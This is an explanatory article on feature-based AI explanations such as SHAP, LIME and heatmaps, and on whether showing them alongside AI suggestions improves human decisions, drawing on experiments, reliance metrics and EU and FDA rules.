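# Feature-based explanations of AI suggestions, and whether showing them immediately improves human decisions

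## What a feature-based explanation shows and how its effect is measured

Many organisations use software that gives an answer to a person, who then makes the final decision. For example, a bank's model scores loan applications, a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, and a payment company's model flags transactions that look like fraud. The software's answer or score is the AI suggestion. The software computes it from features, which are single pieces of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a message, or a region of an X-ray. A feature-based explanation shows which features pushed the AI towards its suggestion, and usually indicates how strongly.

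In immediate display, a common design, the suggestion and its explanation appear together before the person has given any answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called this "simple explainable AI" in *To Trust or to Think*. Designers and some researchers hope that people who can see the reasons behind a suggestion will notice when it is wrong and overrule it. Other researchers expect the display to make people defer to the AI more, and others think the effect depends on how easily a person can check the suggestion. To test any of these views, an experimenter has to know what the display contains, which groups to compare and what to count.

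### A loan application on a screen

Suppose a loan officer opens an application in a tool whose model uses just two features, the applicant's income and existing debt. The top of the screen shows the suggestion, "decline", and a default-risk score of 65 out of 100. The average applicant scores 50. Two horizontal bars appear below the score. The debt bar is red, extends to the right and is labeled +22.5, while the income bar is blue, extends to the left and is labeled −7.5. The officer can read the chart as a sum, 50 + 22.5 − 7.5 = 65.

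Screens used in practice show more than this. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a review screen that mirrors professional risk tools. It shows a score between 0 and 1, the case's percentile, and a plot of where the case falls among all the others. Next to these, a bar chart shows the four features with the largest contributions. Below the chart are reason codes, short sentences that the software generates from the same numbers, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Analysts can look up the raw values in a separate panel. One of the models on this screen, for card fraud, used 54 features, so the chart leaves out 50 of them, and the four bars need not add up to the score. The reason codes leave out even more, since a sentence about a high age doesn't show how much the age mattered.

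Explanations for text usually highlight words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrated this on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The display coloured the most influential words in the post, with one colour for each label, and repeated them in a bar chart beside it. In their medical example, a model has labelled a patient as having flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For photographs, they divided the picture into patches of similar pixels, kept the patches that favoured the label and greyed out the rest. A heatmap similarly overlays colour on the image, most strongly where the model's score depended most on what was there.

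### Shapley values

The two bars on the loan screen are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly when the amount each member adds depends on who has already joined. In an explanation, the features take the place of the members, and the change in the score takes the place of the proceeds. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the idea into a widely used tool called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

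The calculation starts from the score under every combination of known features. With two features there are four combinations.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50 |
| Income only | 40 |
| Debt only | 70 |
| Income and debt | 65 |

The contribution of income depends on whether it is added before or after debt. Adding income first moves the score from 50 to 40, a change of −10. Adding it after debt moves the score from 70 to 65, a change of −5. The Shapley value of income is the average over the two orders, −7.5. For debt, the changes are +20 (from 50 to 70) and +25 (from 40 to 65), which average +22.5. The two Shapley values add up to +15, the total change in the score from 50 to 65.

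With more features the principle is the same but there are more orders to average over. For a model with d features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only those features. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The bracket on the right is the change in the score when i is added to S. The fraction on the left is the share of all possible orders of the features in which the features before i are exactly those in S. With two features, the fraction is ½ for both the empty set and the set containing the other feature, so the formula gives the simple averages above.

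An advantage of this rule is that the bars account for the whole score. In a credit-default example in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a model's prediction for one borrower is 1.00 and the average prediction is 0.53. The contributions add up to the difference of 0.47, and the current unpaid balance accounts for 0.36 of it. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input must have a contribution of zero. If someone changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution must not shrink.

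The drawback is the amount of computing required. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so twenty features give more than a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty features. Beyond that, software either samples combinations and estimates the rest or, for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate the exact answer quickly.

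An average over orders is also hard to interpret on a screen. Without the applicant's debt as an input, the model's score would fall from 65 to 40, a drop of 25 rather than the average of 22.5. None of these figures predicts what would happen if the applicant paid off half the debt, because the calculation doesn't test that change. A loan officer could easily mistake the debt bar for either the 25-point drop or such a prediction.

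### LIME

The other well-known method is older by a year. Ribeiro and colleagues called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the model's inner workings and only has to be able to run it. "Local" means that the explanation covers one case and others close to it. For a newsgroup post or a photograph the steps are these:

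1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each either present or absent. For a text the parts are words, and for a photograph they are patches.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its scores.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ is a width that the designer picks. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight below 0.02.
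5. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted scores, with a cap on how many parts it may use. Its coefficients become the bars or the highlights.

For a table of numbers, such as the loan application, the copies have slightly different incomes and debts instead of missing words. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction from a model of a thousand decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

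The linear model in the last step only approximates the real model, and it will do so poorly if the real model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can show.

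LIME and SHAP are mathematically related. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear fit, which LIME uses, can recover Shapley values exactly if the weights follow a particular formula that favours copies keeping nearly all or nearly none of the features. LIME's own weights do not follow that formula, so its bars need not add up to the score. The bars can also change from one run to the next because the copies are random. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that small changes in the sampling can give the same patient a different explanation.

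In an example from the same primer, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a model to predict heart disease and used both SHAP and LIME to explain its low-risk prediction for one patient. In the SHAP chart, the largest downward contribution was the patient's type of chest pain, at −0.15. In the LIME chart, chest pain contributed only −0.02, and the largest downward contribution was the absence of angina during exercise, at −0.13. Both charts showed one feature of the patient's electrocardiogram raising the risk. A cardiologist shown only one of the charts would have seen a different main reason for the low score depending on which chart it was.

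Many image heatmaps instead use the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. The gradient can understate a feature's importance, which Sarpong and Commey illustrate with a one-feature model whose score is 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.993, and the feature accounts for all of that rise. But at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a heatmap of slopes would barely highlight the feature. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the slopes from a reference point to the case being explained.

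### What "absent" means

The loan example gave a score of 40 "with income only", but the model needs both income and debt to produce a score. The software therefore has to fill in a debt figure, and the figure it chooses affects every bar.

A common approach is to keep the applicant's real income, take debt figures from a sample of past applicants, run the model on each combination and average the scores. This is called the marginal or interventional definition, and it treats income and debt as unrelated. The conditional definition takes debt figures only from past applicants with a similar income. If people with high incomes tend to have less debt, the two definitions give different averages. Suppose that under the conditional definition the score is 30 with income only and 75 with debt only, while the other two scores stay at 50 and 65. Income now contributes −15 and debt +30. The income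 bar is twice as long as before, although the applicant, the model and the 15-point change are the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the marginal and conditional definitions on real loans. They trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. Then they reset the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because the conditional definition shares credit among correlated features, including features the model never uses. In a second test, on health-survey data from 25,535 people, they trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still got some of the credit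 under the conditional definition, because it correlates with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the marginal definition suits people who want to know about the model and the conditional one suits people who want to know about patterns in the data. The marginal definition therefore seems the better fit for a loan officer judging a suggestion. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the marginal definition requires running the model on combinations unlike anything in the data, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, where the model's behaviour may mean little. The same paper notes that investigators sometimes want an unused feature to receive credit. In redlining, for example, a lender discriminates through a stand-in such as the neighbourhood, and a bar for the hidden characteristic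 would help to expose the discrimination.

A designer might replace the missing value with a single fixed figure, such as zero or the average, and the choice of figure affects the explanation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, in a case where both equal 1 and the score is therefore 1. If the reference point has both features at 0, each gets half the credit. If it has the first at 1 and the second at 0, the second gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. Similarly, a loan applicant could be compared with a typical customer or with someone on the same income, and in the second case income drops out of the explanation. The sample of past applicants also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that a random sample of rows and a summary of the same data into clusters lead to different target values,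 not just to better or worse estimates of one value.

The proof that Shapley values are unique holds only once someone has fixed the score for every combination of features, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that there are many ways to do this. Explanations from different families of methods differ even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Whether these differences matter to the people who look at the charts is a separate question. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight definitions of Shapley values with analysts, and none reliably improved accuracy.

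### What the bars leave out

Even a perfectly computed explanation describes the model, not the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In this simplified example, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. The model predicts diabetes from the reading and the carbohydrate. Surprisingly, in its Shapley values, a bigger breakfast counts against diabetes.

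A large breakfast lowers the predicted chance of diabetes because it offers another explanation for high glucose, not because it protects people from the disease. For example, a glucose reading of 125 is 40 points above the base of 85. A breakfast with a carbohydrate figure of 100 accounts for all 40 points, so there is no need to suspect diabetes. Without breakfast, diabetes is the likely explanation. The predictor is right to use breakfast in this way, and the bar fairly describes how it does so, but a reader would be wrong to take the bar for a fact about health. To avoid this error, the reader must already know that breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, which the chart does not show. Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly warn clinicians that the contributions reflect associations the model has learned, not causes.

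Highlighted images can be misread in a similar way, because people commonly assume that the bright region contains something that helps to tell the classes apart. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the highlighting depends more on what stands out in the image than on what is informative for the task. A harsher criticism is that SHAP can misdescribe the model itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents small artificial models for which the SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter. It is less clear how often this happens in models that people use.

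For a decision-maker, the most important omission is that the bars do not indicate whether the suggestion is right. The software computes them from the model, the applicant's features and some background data, without using the true outcome. Suppose two applicants have the same income and debt, but one will repay the loan and the other will default. Both get a score of 65, with bars of +22.5 and −7.5. The bars add up correctly for both applicants, although the suggestion is wrong for one of them.

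A feature-based explanation therefore cannot expose an error by itself. It can help only if the person has relevant knowledge to check it against. For example, the officer might know that the applicant cleared most of the debt last week, so a long debt bar would be a good reason to distrust the score. Or the officer might see a long bar for something that should be irrelevant, such as the day the application arrived. Without such knowledge, the officer learns how the model reached 65 but can't judge any better whether 65 is correct.

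### Three groups to compare

To test whether people use explanations this way, experimenters vary what people see on screen, either between groups given the same cases or from case to case for each person. The three main conditions are no-AI, where people see only the case; suggestion-only, where they also see the AI's suggestion; and explanation, where they see the case, the suggestion and the explanation.

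The effect of the explanation is the difference in performance between the explanation condition and the suggestion-only condition. Suppose people get 70 cases out of 100 right on their own, 77 with the suggestion, and 77 with the suggestion and its explanation. A study without the suggestion-only group would show a gain of seven points over unaided people, and readers might credit the explanation even though it added nothing. The no-AI group is still useful because it shows how hard the cases are for people and whether the AI helps at all.

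The AI's suggestions should also be identical in every condition that includes them. If one group sees more wrong suggestions than another, its results will differ even if the explanation has no effect.

### Counting reliance

An AI suggestion may be right or wrong, and a person may accept or reject it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Error recovery is rejecting a wrong suggestion and giving the right answer.

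When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong suggestion gets the right answer, so recovery is the reverse of overreliance. With more options, a person can avoid overreliance without recovering from the AI's error. For example, a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can see that the AI is wrong and still pick another wrong diagnosis.

These outcomes are worth counting separately because accuracy can hide them. The following example uses invented figures and extends the example of the three groups. An AI judges 100 loan cases, with approve or decline as the only possible answers, and is right on 75 of them.

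| | No AI | Suggestion only | Suggestion with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 75 cases where the AI is right | 55 | 64 | 68 |
| Correct decisions on the 25 cases where the AI is wrong | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Correct decisions in all | 70 | 77 | 77 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 12 | 16 |
| Right suggestions rejected | – | 11 | 7 |

Adding the explanation raises agreement with right suggestions from 64 to 68 and agreement with wrong ones from 12 to 16. The four extra good decisions cancel the four extra bad ones, so accuracy stays at 77, but the number of AI errors that get past the officer rises by a third. As rates, overreliance rises from 48% to 64% of the wrong suggestions, error recovery falls from 52% to 36%, and underreliance falls from about 15% to 9% of the right suggestions. Officers have become more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right.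 If the bank employs them mainly to catch the model's mistakes, the explanation has made the arrangement worse, and a report of accuracy alone would not show the harm.

The tie at 77 also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people's rates of agreement with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same, both with and without the explanation, but the AI were right on 90 cases out of 100, accuracy would rise from 82 without the explanation to about 85 with it. If the AI were right on only 50, accuracy would fall from about 69 to 63. The same shift in behaviour could therefore appear as a benefit, no effect or harm in different studies. Experimenters often choose the share of wrong suggestions, so a change in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

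Studies do not always report enough to show whether people relied on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy and thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Eight gave the agreement fraction, the share of all suggestions that people accept. In the loan example it would rise from 76% to 84%, but that rise alone does not show whether decisions improved. Many of the studies also asked people how much they trusted the system or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate, since people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

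The usual definition of overreliance counts every accepted wrong suggestion, even if the person would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the example, people in the suggestion-only group accept 12 of the 25 wrong suggestions, but people without AI get 10 of those 25 cases wrong anyway, so most of the 12 may be mistakes the officer would have made independently. Someone who ignored the suggestions and tossed a coin would also accept about half of the wrong ones.

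Experimenters can tell whether people deferred to the AI or happened to agree with it by asking for an answer first, then showing the suggestion and allowing a revision. They can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to a right suggestion, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite a wrong one. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of this two-step procedure. But it does not reproduce the situation of the loan officer, who sees everything at once, because participants have already committed to an answer. When the suggestion is shown immediately, there is no first answer, so experimenters have to compare the results with those of a group that had no AI. This comparison can show that people as a group made more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong (16 with the explanation and 10 unaided), but not which of those mistakes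 any one person would have avoided.

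## The case for showing the reasons together with the suggestion

A loan officer who sees only "decline" and a score of 65, and who disagrees, can't tell whether the model picked up something they missed or made a mistake. The debt bar, which shows how much the applicant's debt affected the score, gives the officer something specific to check. They have a reason to reject the suggestion if the debt figure is out of date, and a reason to accept it if the figure is correct and they had overlooked it.

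Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, drew two predictions from this error-checking argument for explanations. People who see an explanation should overrule more of the AI's wrong suggestions, which would reduce overreliance, and follow more of its right ones, which would reduce underreliance.

### Spotting a bad reason

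Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly for this purpose. Their newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of the posts they held back for testing. But the words it relied on included "Posting", which comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in more than a fifth of the training posts, nearly all of them from the atheism group. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can see that this is a bad reason, but couldn't discover it from the accuracy figure.

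In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model at first. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

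However, the students were judging a whole model and saw several predictions together. A loan officer judges one suggestion at a time, usually from a model that is right for good reasons in most cases.

### What has to be true for this to work

An example with invented numbers shows how much explanations could help. Suppose the AI is wrong on 25 of 100 loan cases. Suppose also that an expert would find something suspicious in the explanation, such as an outdated debt figure, for 15 of the 25 wrong suggestions and 3 of the 75 right ones. A loan officer who rejects those 18 suggestions and accepts the other 82 gets 87 cases right, 12 more than the AI alone.

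The gain depends on the explanation looking suspicious more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If the bars looked suspicious just as often when the AI was right (45 of those 75 cases), the same officer would get only 45 cases right overall. The officer also has to look at the chart and know enough to judge it. If officers study the chart in half the cases and have the relevant knowledge in half of those, the gain shrinks from 12 cases to three.

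Some errors are much easier to see than others. A wrong input or an irrelevant feature can stand out, as the debt figure and the word "Posting" did. A small mistake in how much a feature counts is nearly invisible, because few officers could say whether +22.5 is too much for a given debt. If the model is missing a fact, such as that the applicant is about to lose their job, the chart looks normal. An officer who knows about the job could notice that the model hadn't counted it if the chart listed every feature, as it can for a model with two features, but not if it shows only four out of 54.

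The explanation must also be faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model did. This is hard to assume, because SHAP and LIME can give different main reasons for the same prediction, as they did for the heart-disease patient. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unreliable and that an adversary can fool the methods that produce them.

When experiments find no benefit from explanations, defenders mostly stress that people need relevant knowledge to use them. Senoner and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used lay people or simplified tasks, so many participants had little knowledge to compare with the explanation. This objection is fair, but it limits the argument to settings where the person knows something useful that the model doesn't. Even expertise may not be enough. In a trial that showed clinicians some deliberately biased models, Jabbour,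 Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a gain of only 1.5 percentage points from explanations.

### Why the design became common

Showing the reasons immediately is easy to add to an existing system. LIME and SHAP work on a model after training, so a developer can keep the existing model and put a chart next to its score. To use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree, an organisation would have to replace the model it already has. It can also use the LIME or SHAP output in reason codes, audit records and letters to customers.

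Immediate display also fits the user's existing routine. Officers open the case, see everything at once and decide. Requiring them to give their own answer first adds a step to every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses a design by user preference will tend to choose immediate display.

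In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), visitors to an art festival played a mushroom-picking game with an AI's help. Visual explanations improved their decisions, as in an earlier online version, but this time had no significant effect on trust or acceptance.

Explanations are now common in research on medical AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of how clinicians and AI work together, counted 53 studies on explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty, and found both good and bad effects. Explanations would be popular even if they didn't improve decisions, because they are easy to add and users like them, so their popularity is weak evidence that they help.

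### Rules that ask for reasons

Legal rules give organisations another motive to produce explanations, but many of these rules are meant for someone other than the decision-maker. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders since the 1970s to tell rejected applicants either the specific reasons for the decision or how to request them. Telling an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, whether it relied on a simple scorecard or a complicated model.

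A lender could meet this duty without showing the loan officer a chart, because the software could calculate the reasons after the decision and put them in a letter to the applicant. The letter may still expose a mistake, since the applicant knows best whether the debt figure is out of date. But the applicant would catch the error only after the refusal, and the letter is not evidence that a chart on the officer's screen would have prevented it.

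The *EU AI Act* has separate articles for the two purposes. Article 86 concerns the person affected. If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a person who considers themselves harmed can ask for an explanation. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Article 86 covers the loan example.

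According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what might help with interpretation, so a provider need not attach a feature chart to every suggestion. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A chart could help them interpret the output but make it harder for them to stay aware of this bias.

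Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but a European Union amendment signed on 8 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. It is unclear how much effect Article 86 can have before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until then either.

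US medical regulation comes closer to the error-checking argument. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the exemption. One of the four conditions is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. A developer who shows the basis clearly may therefore avoid much regulation.

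The FDA recommends a plain description of the software's inputs, its method, the data behind that method and the results of validation. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and a warning if expected data are missing. The FDA says professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient in front of them, which is the part a feature-based explanation could supply.

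Software that analyses medical images remains a device however good its explanations are. The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as a device, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The agency thus accepts that an explanation is of little use to someone without time to examine it. Even when professionals have time, the condition concerns what the software is intended to let them do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but its recommendations don't include measuring how many wrong suggestions professionals accept.

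### The Siemens and X-ray experiments

Senoner and colleagues provide some of the best direct support for the error-checking view. They compared people who saw only the suggestion with people who also saw an explanation, recruited participants who did similar work for a living, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Fifty-six workers took part. The analysis excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every product, leaving 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 images of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per image. Twenty-eight of the images showed defects such as missing or wrong components.

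Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. The only addition for workers in the explanation group was a heatmap showing where the board differed from normal. The researchers told both groups that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was.

The second experiment, run online in 2024, used the same design with 113 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.5 years' experience. They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one.

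Because most images were normal, the main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of abnormal images people caught and the share of normal images they passed. Someone who passed every image would score 50%. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. It found 92.9% of the defective boards and 71.4% of the X-rays with lesions.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
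|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong suggestions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The share of defects that workers found also rose by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4), or about three more of the 28. The differences in decision time were small and not statistically significant, so the better decisions didn't come from slower work.

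The workers' results match both predictions. Their overreliance fell from 13.6% to 3.1% of the wrong suggestions, and their underreliance from 6.5% to 1.4% of the right ones. The radiologists' results match only one. With the heatmap, they rejected fewer right suggestions, but they also overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7% without it). That difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the heatmap helped them catch the AI's errors. Their gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that they wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of the clear X-rays without the heatmap and 23% with it.

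There were also very few errors to catch. Judging from its accuracy figures, the AI misjudged five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, with two misses and three false alarms in each set. Workers with the heatmap got about ten more boards right than workers without it, nearly all of them boards the AI had judged correctly. On the five boards the AI misjudged, the improvement was half a board per worker. This was statistically significant, so other workers would probably also do better on those five boards with the heatmap, but the test can't establish whether heatmaps would reveal other kinds of error.

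### Why the heatmap helped

A worker who sees only a low quality score knows that something may be wrong, but not where on a board full of small parts. The heatmap marks the spot, so the worker can compare it with the reference image and see within seconds whether a component is missing or the wrong way round. The worker can recognize a false alarm just as quickly. Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as causes of wrong predictions, and a worker who finds only dust at the marked spot can safely approve the board.

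Expert knowledge seems to have mattered less than the argument implies. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7), nearly as much as for the factory workers. Most people can see that a part is missing once they know where to look and what the board should look like.

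Chest X-rays are harder to check in this way. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a faint shadow, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion, with no image of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. This could explain why the heatmap reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists overrule the AI's mistakes, although the experiment did not test this.

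The experiments also didn't separate the effect of showing the AI's reasons from the effect of showing where a defect might be. A plain box around the suspicious part might have helped as much as the heatmap. For a loan, the equivalent would be pointing to something the officer can verify on the spot, such as a figure that doesn't match the applicant's bank statement. A debt bar of +22.5 usually can't be checked this way, because the officer can confirm the debt but can't see whether the applicant will default.

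The results also depend on where the highlights fall. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024) ran two experiments that simulated quality inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants always saw the AI's verdict on a mould of chocolate bars, and in half of the experiment they also saw highlights justifying it. The highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of image heatmaps, found that heatmaps can help but null effects and even costs are quite common. The Siemens result is therefore good evidence of what a heatmap can do in a favourable task, but pooled analyses such as Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human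 task performance*, are a better guide to the average effect.

Abnormal images were also more common in the experiments than participants would normally see, as Senoner and colleagues note. In both experiments, 14% of the images were abnormal, whereas they put lung nodules at roughly one in 500 chest X-rays. The comparison between the groups is fair because both saw the same images. But a radiologist who reads hundreds of normal X-rays between lesions may examine each heatmap less carefully than one who sees 50 images in a single sitting and finds a lesion in one of every seven.

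## The case that immediate explanations encourage people to defer

The error-checking argument depends on a loan officer checking whether the bars make sense for each applicant. Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely do this. Judging an explanation takes effort, and people avoid effort when they can. An officer with forty applications to review is likely to settle on a general rule about the AI, such as "it's usually right" or "follow it when it's confident". A chart of reasons makes the AI look competent even to an officer who barely reads the chart, so the officer follows the AI's suggestions more often.

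Like the error-checking argument, this one predicts that officers who see explanations will accept more of the AI's right suggestions, but it predicts that they will accept more of the wrong ones too.

### Fast and slow thinking

Buçinca and colleagues draw on dual-process theory from psychology, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People use System 1 for most everyday decisions because it usually works, and much expert skill consists of it. But it produces predictable mistakes, and people often don't notice when a case calls for slower thought.

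Deference is an interpretation of people's behaviour, since Buçinca and colleagues recorded answers, not thought processes. In their experiment, people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI identified that ingredient 49% of the time, compared with only 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation together. The AI's advice clearly made people's answers much worse on those meals. But no group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation added to the harm.

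Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people learned as an indirect sign of thinking. Their 251 participants compared pairs of meals, for example to decide which contained more fat. Each nutrition fact was relevant to three questions, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. Someone who had thought about the explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" should do better on the final question.

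When people saw a suggestion with its explanation, they achieved on average 34% of the possible improvement while the help was on screen. On later questions they achieved 21%, not significantly better than the 19% for facts where the software had only marked their answer right or wrong. In another experiment, people saw the explanation without the suggestion and had to work out the answer themselves. They later achieved 34% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% for facts where they were only told whether their answer was right.

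People could therefore learn from the explanations, but mostly didn't when they were also shown the answer. The AI in these experiments was always right, so skipping the explanation didn't lower anyone's score. Green arrows pointed to the answer in one design and to the explanation in the other, which may also have affected the results.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study participants as they decided whether to accept an AI's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan. This fits the idea that people read explanations instead of checking the case. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice.

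### When copying looks like improvement

Many experiments have found that people make better decisions when an AI's suggestions come with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people it helped, and would have done better alone than they did with its help. People can then improve just by copying the AI more often, even if they don't understand the explanations.

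Suppose a person working alone is right with probability h and the AI is right with probability m. The person copies the AI in a share q of the cases, picked without any idea of whether it is right, and decides alone in the rest. Expected accuracy is then

(1 − q)h + qm = h + q(m − h)

If the AI is better than the person, m − h is positive and every extra case of copying helps. If they are equally good, copying makes no difference, and the person can beat the AI only by having some sense of when to follow it.

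An experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan (2019), which Bansal and colleagues cite, shows how much copying the AI can raise people's accuracy. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Someone who blindly copied the AI in two-thirds of cases and decided alone in the rest would do about as well as the people who had help.

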